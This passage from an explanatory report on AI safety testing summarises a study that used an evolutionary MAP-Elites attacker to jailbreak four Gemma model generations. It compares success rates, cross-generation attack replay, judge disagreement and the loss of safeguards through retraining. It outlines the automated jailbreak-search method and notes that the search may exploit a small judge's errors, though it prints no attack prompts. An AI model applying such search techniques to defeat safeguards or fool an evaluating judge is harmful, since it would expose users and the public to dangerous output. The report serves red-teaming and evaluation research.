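An alternative is to test every generation with the same automated attacker and judge, then replay the attacks from each model on the others. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) did this with four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models.

The attacker was an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites, which searches for many different solutions instead of a single best one. It kept a grid with one cell for each combination of framing, text disguise and type of harm. With six framings and six disguises, each type of harm had 36 cells. The algorithm started with requests from HarmBench, altered and recombined attacks, and sent them to the model. A judge, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, scored each answer. A new attack replaced the one in its cell if it scored higher. Mitra ran 200 rounds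 of 50 attacks three times per model, with a different random starting point each time.

The success rate is the share of stored attacks that work. It measures how many kinds of attack can succeed after a search, not how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

Mitra published the study twice, with different definitions of a successful attack. The first version, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, counted every answer that was not a refusal as a success. The November 2026 revision counts an attack as successful only if the judge also found the answer harmful.

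| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9 billion | 12 billion | 31 billion |
| Evolved attacks not refused (first version's success rate) | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Evolved attacks that got a harmful answer | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Original requests that got a harmful answer | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was the weakest generation and Gemma 4 the strongest on every measure, so whatever protection Gemma 2 had did not fully carry over to its successor. Mitra suspects that Google disrupted the earlier safety training when it redesigned Gemma 3 to accept images. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so that change alone can't make a model weak. Google may instead have changed the training data or the safety training, or the search may have found more attacks because Gemma 3 was more capable. Outsiders can't tell which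 explanation is right without details of the training.

### What a failed replay shows

The first version of Mitra's paper offered evidence that Gemma 4's protection went beyond known attacks. When he replayed other generations' attacks on Gemma 4, it failed to refuse 14% to 18% of them, compared with 44% to 46% for Gemma 3. Google presumably had not trained Gemma 4 on these attacks, so the lower rate suggested a broad improvement.

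The revision weakens this argument. Most of the answers that were not refusals were harmless. Under the stricter definition, the replayed attacks succeeded 1.4% to 2.8% of the time on Gemma 4, but they also rarely succeeded on the other models, with rates of 4.5% to 6.7% on Gemma 3 and 4.7% to 7.9% on Gemma 1.

Gemma 1 is a useful control because nobody could have repaired it against the attacks that Mitra later evolved on its successors. More than 92% of those attacks still failed on it, probably because 200 rounds of evolution had fitted them closely to the model they came from. This close fit may also explain most of the low transfer to Gemma 4. Gemma 4 resisted somewhat better than Gemma 1, but Mitra treats this ordering as only indicative because results varied so much between runs.

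Replaying old attacks can also make a weaker model look safer. The attacks evolved on Gemma 2 worked 19.0% of the time on that model, but only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time when replayed on Gemma 3. If Google had tested Gemma 3 only by replaying them, it might have concluded that the new model was much better protected. In a fresh search on Gemma 3, however, 33.7% of attacks worked. Developers therefore need to search for new attacks as well as replay old ones.

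Mitra replayed the attacks unchanged, which a real attacker has no reason to do. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on earlier versions of Grok often worked on later ones with minimal adaptation, though it did not measure this systematically. The two results may be compatible, because an attack's exact wording can stop working while the idea behind it still works. A better test of durability would give an attacker the old attacks and measure how much work it takes to adapt them.

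### Progress in some dangers and not others

The averages hide large differences between kinds of harm. These are the shares of evolved attacks that got a harmful answer:

| Kind of harm | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Illegal activities | 9.3% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 0% |
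| General harm | 26.4% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Harassment | 5.6% | 0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

The attack success rate on Gemma 4 fell to zero in three categories under both definitions of success, but it stayed high for misinformation. The misinformation rate was 76.9% in the first version, and under the stricter definition, an average of about 19 of the 36 combinations of framing and disguise still worked.

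Mitra doesn't explain the difference. Google may have concentrated on the categories most likely to lead to serious harm, which would be sensible. AISI's point about harmless uses may also apply. Few users need a model's help with a dangerous pathogen, but a model that wouldn't write one-sided or invented articles would refuse harmless requests from many columnists and novelists.

The success rate of cybercrime attacks depended heavily on how success was defined. Gemma 4 failed to refuse 48.1% of these attacks, but the judge found harm in only 1.9% of its answers. A developer who counted every non-refusal as a success would have made cybercrime a high priority for repair, although the model's answers were already mostly harmless.

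### Three runs and a small judge

With three runs per model, the study can't establish that any two generations differ. Every Gemma 3 run had a higher success rate than every Gemma 2 run, and even that isn't enough. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them put every run of one model above every run of the other. If the models were really the same, chance would produce one of those two results 2 times in 20, for a p-value of 0.10, while researchers usually require less than 0.05.

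The first version reported p-values of about 0.03 for the changes from Gemma 1 to Gemma 2 and from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. It described the improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 as not statistically significant. Mitra withdrew both p-values after tracing them to a software error, and the revision doesn't claim that any of the three changes is statistically significant.

Results on the original requests also give some support for the decline in Gemma 3. Gemma 2 gave harmful answers to about 21 of the 400 requests, and Gemma 3 to about 45. A gap that size would be unlikely to arise by chance if the requests were an independent random sample, but many HarmBench requests resemble one another.

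All these results depend on the 8-billion-parameter judge. Mitra had a larger model check 52 of the answers. The two judges agreed on 96.2% of refusals, but the larger one confirmed only 34 of the 46 answers that the smaller one had rated harmful, including 6 of 9 on misinformation and 5 of 10 on copyright. Their agreement about harm was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure may be low partly because Mitra picked answers with high harm scores, and such agreement measures tend to be low when nearly every answer has the same label. In addition, the evolutionary search kept the attacks that the small judge scored highest, so it may have favored attacks that exploited that judge's mistakes.

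The models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters, so nobody can separate the effect of better safety training from that of size. One author ran the study on one family of models, using only text. Gemma 4's low rate in particular needs confirmation from another team with more runs and a stronger judge.

### Retrained copies and rival models

The next model someone uses may be a retrained copy of the current one. FAR.AI's retraining of GPT-4 showed that even harmless examples can remove a closed model's safeguards, so a customer who retrains a model only to write better invoices could accidentally weaken its protection. AISI says that access to retraining services may create weaknesses that are difficult to mitigate. A developer would have to repeat its attacks on the retrained copies, because testing the original can't detect safeguards lost in retraining.

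Filtering the training data may not always solve this. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering worked well and selectively in open protein models, but that the protection did not necessarily survive retraining. So O'Brien and colleagues' more encouraging results with language models may not apply to specialised biological models.

Another company's model may also reach the same capability without the same safeguards. AISI expects this to happen because the cost of building a model of a given ability has fallen quickly. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models are still useful because they delay when dangerous help becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and defenders time to prepare.

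That delay may be short. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even if a company carried its cyber safeguards over perfectly to its next model, an attacker might wait only about half a year for an open model that could do much of what the company's earlier model could.
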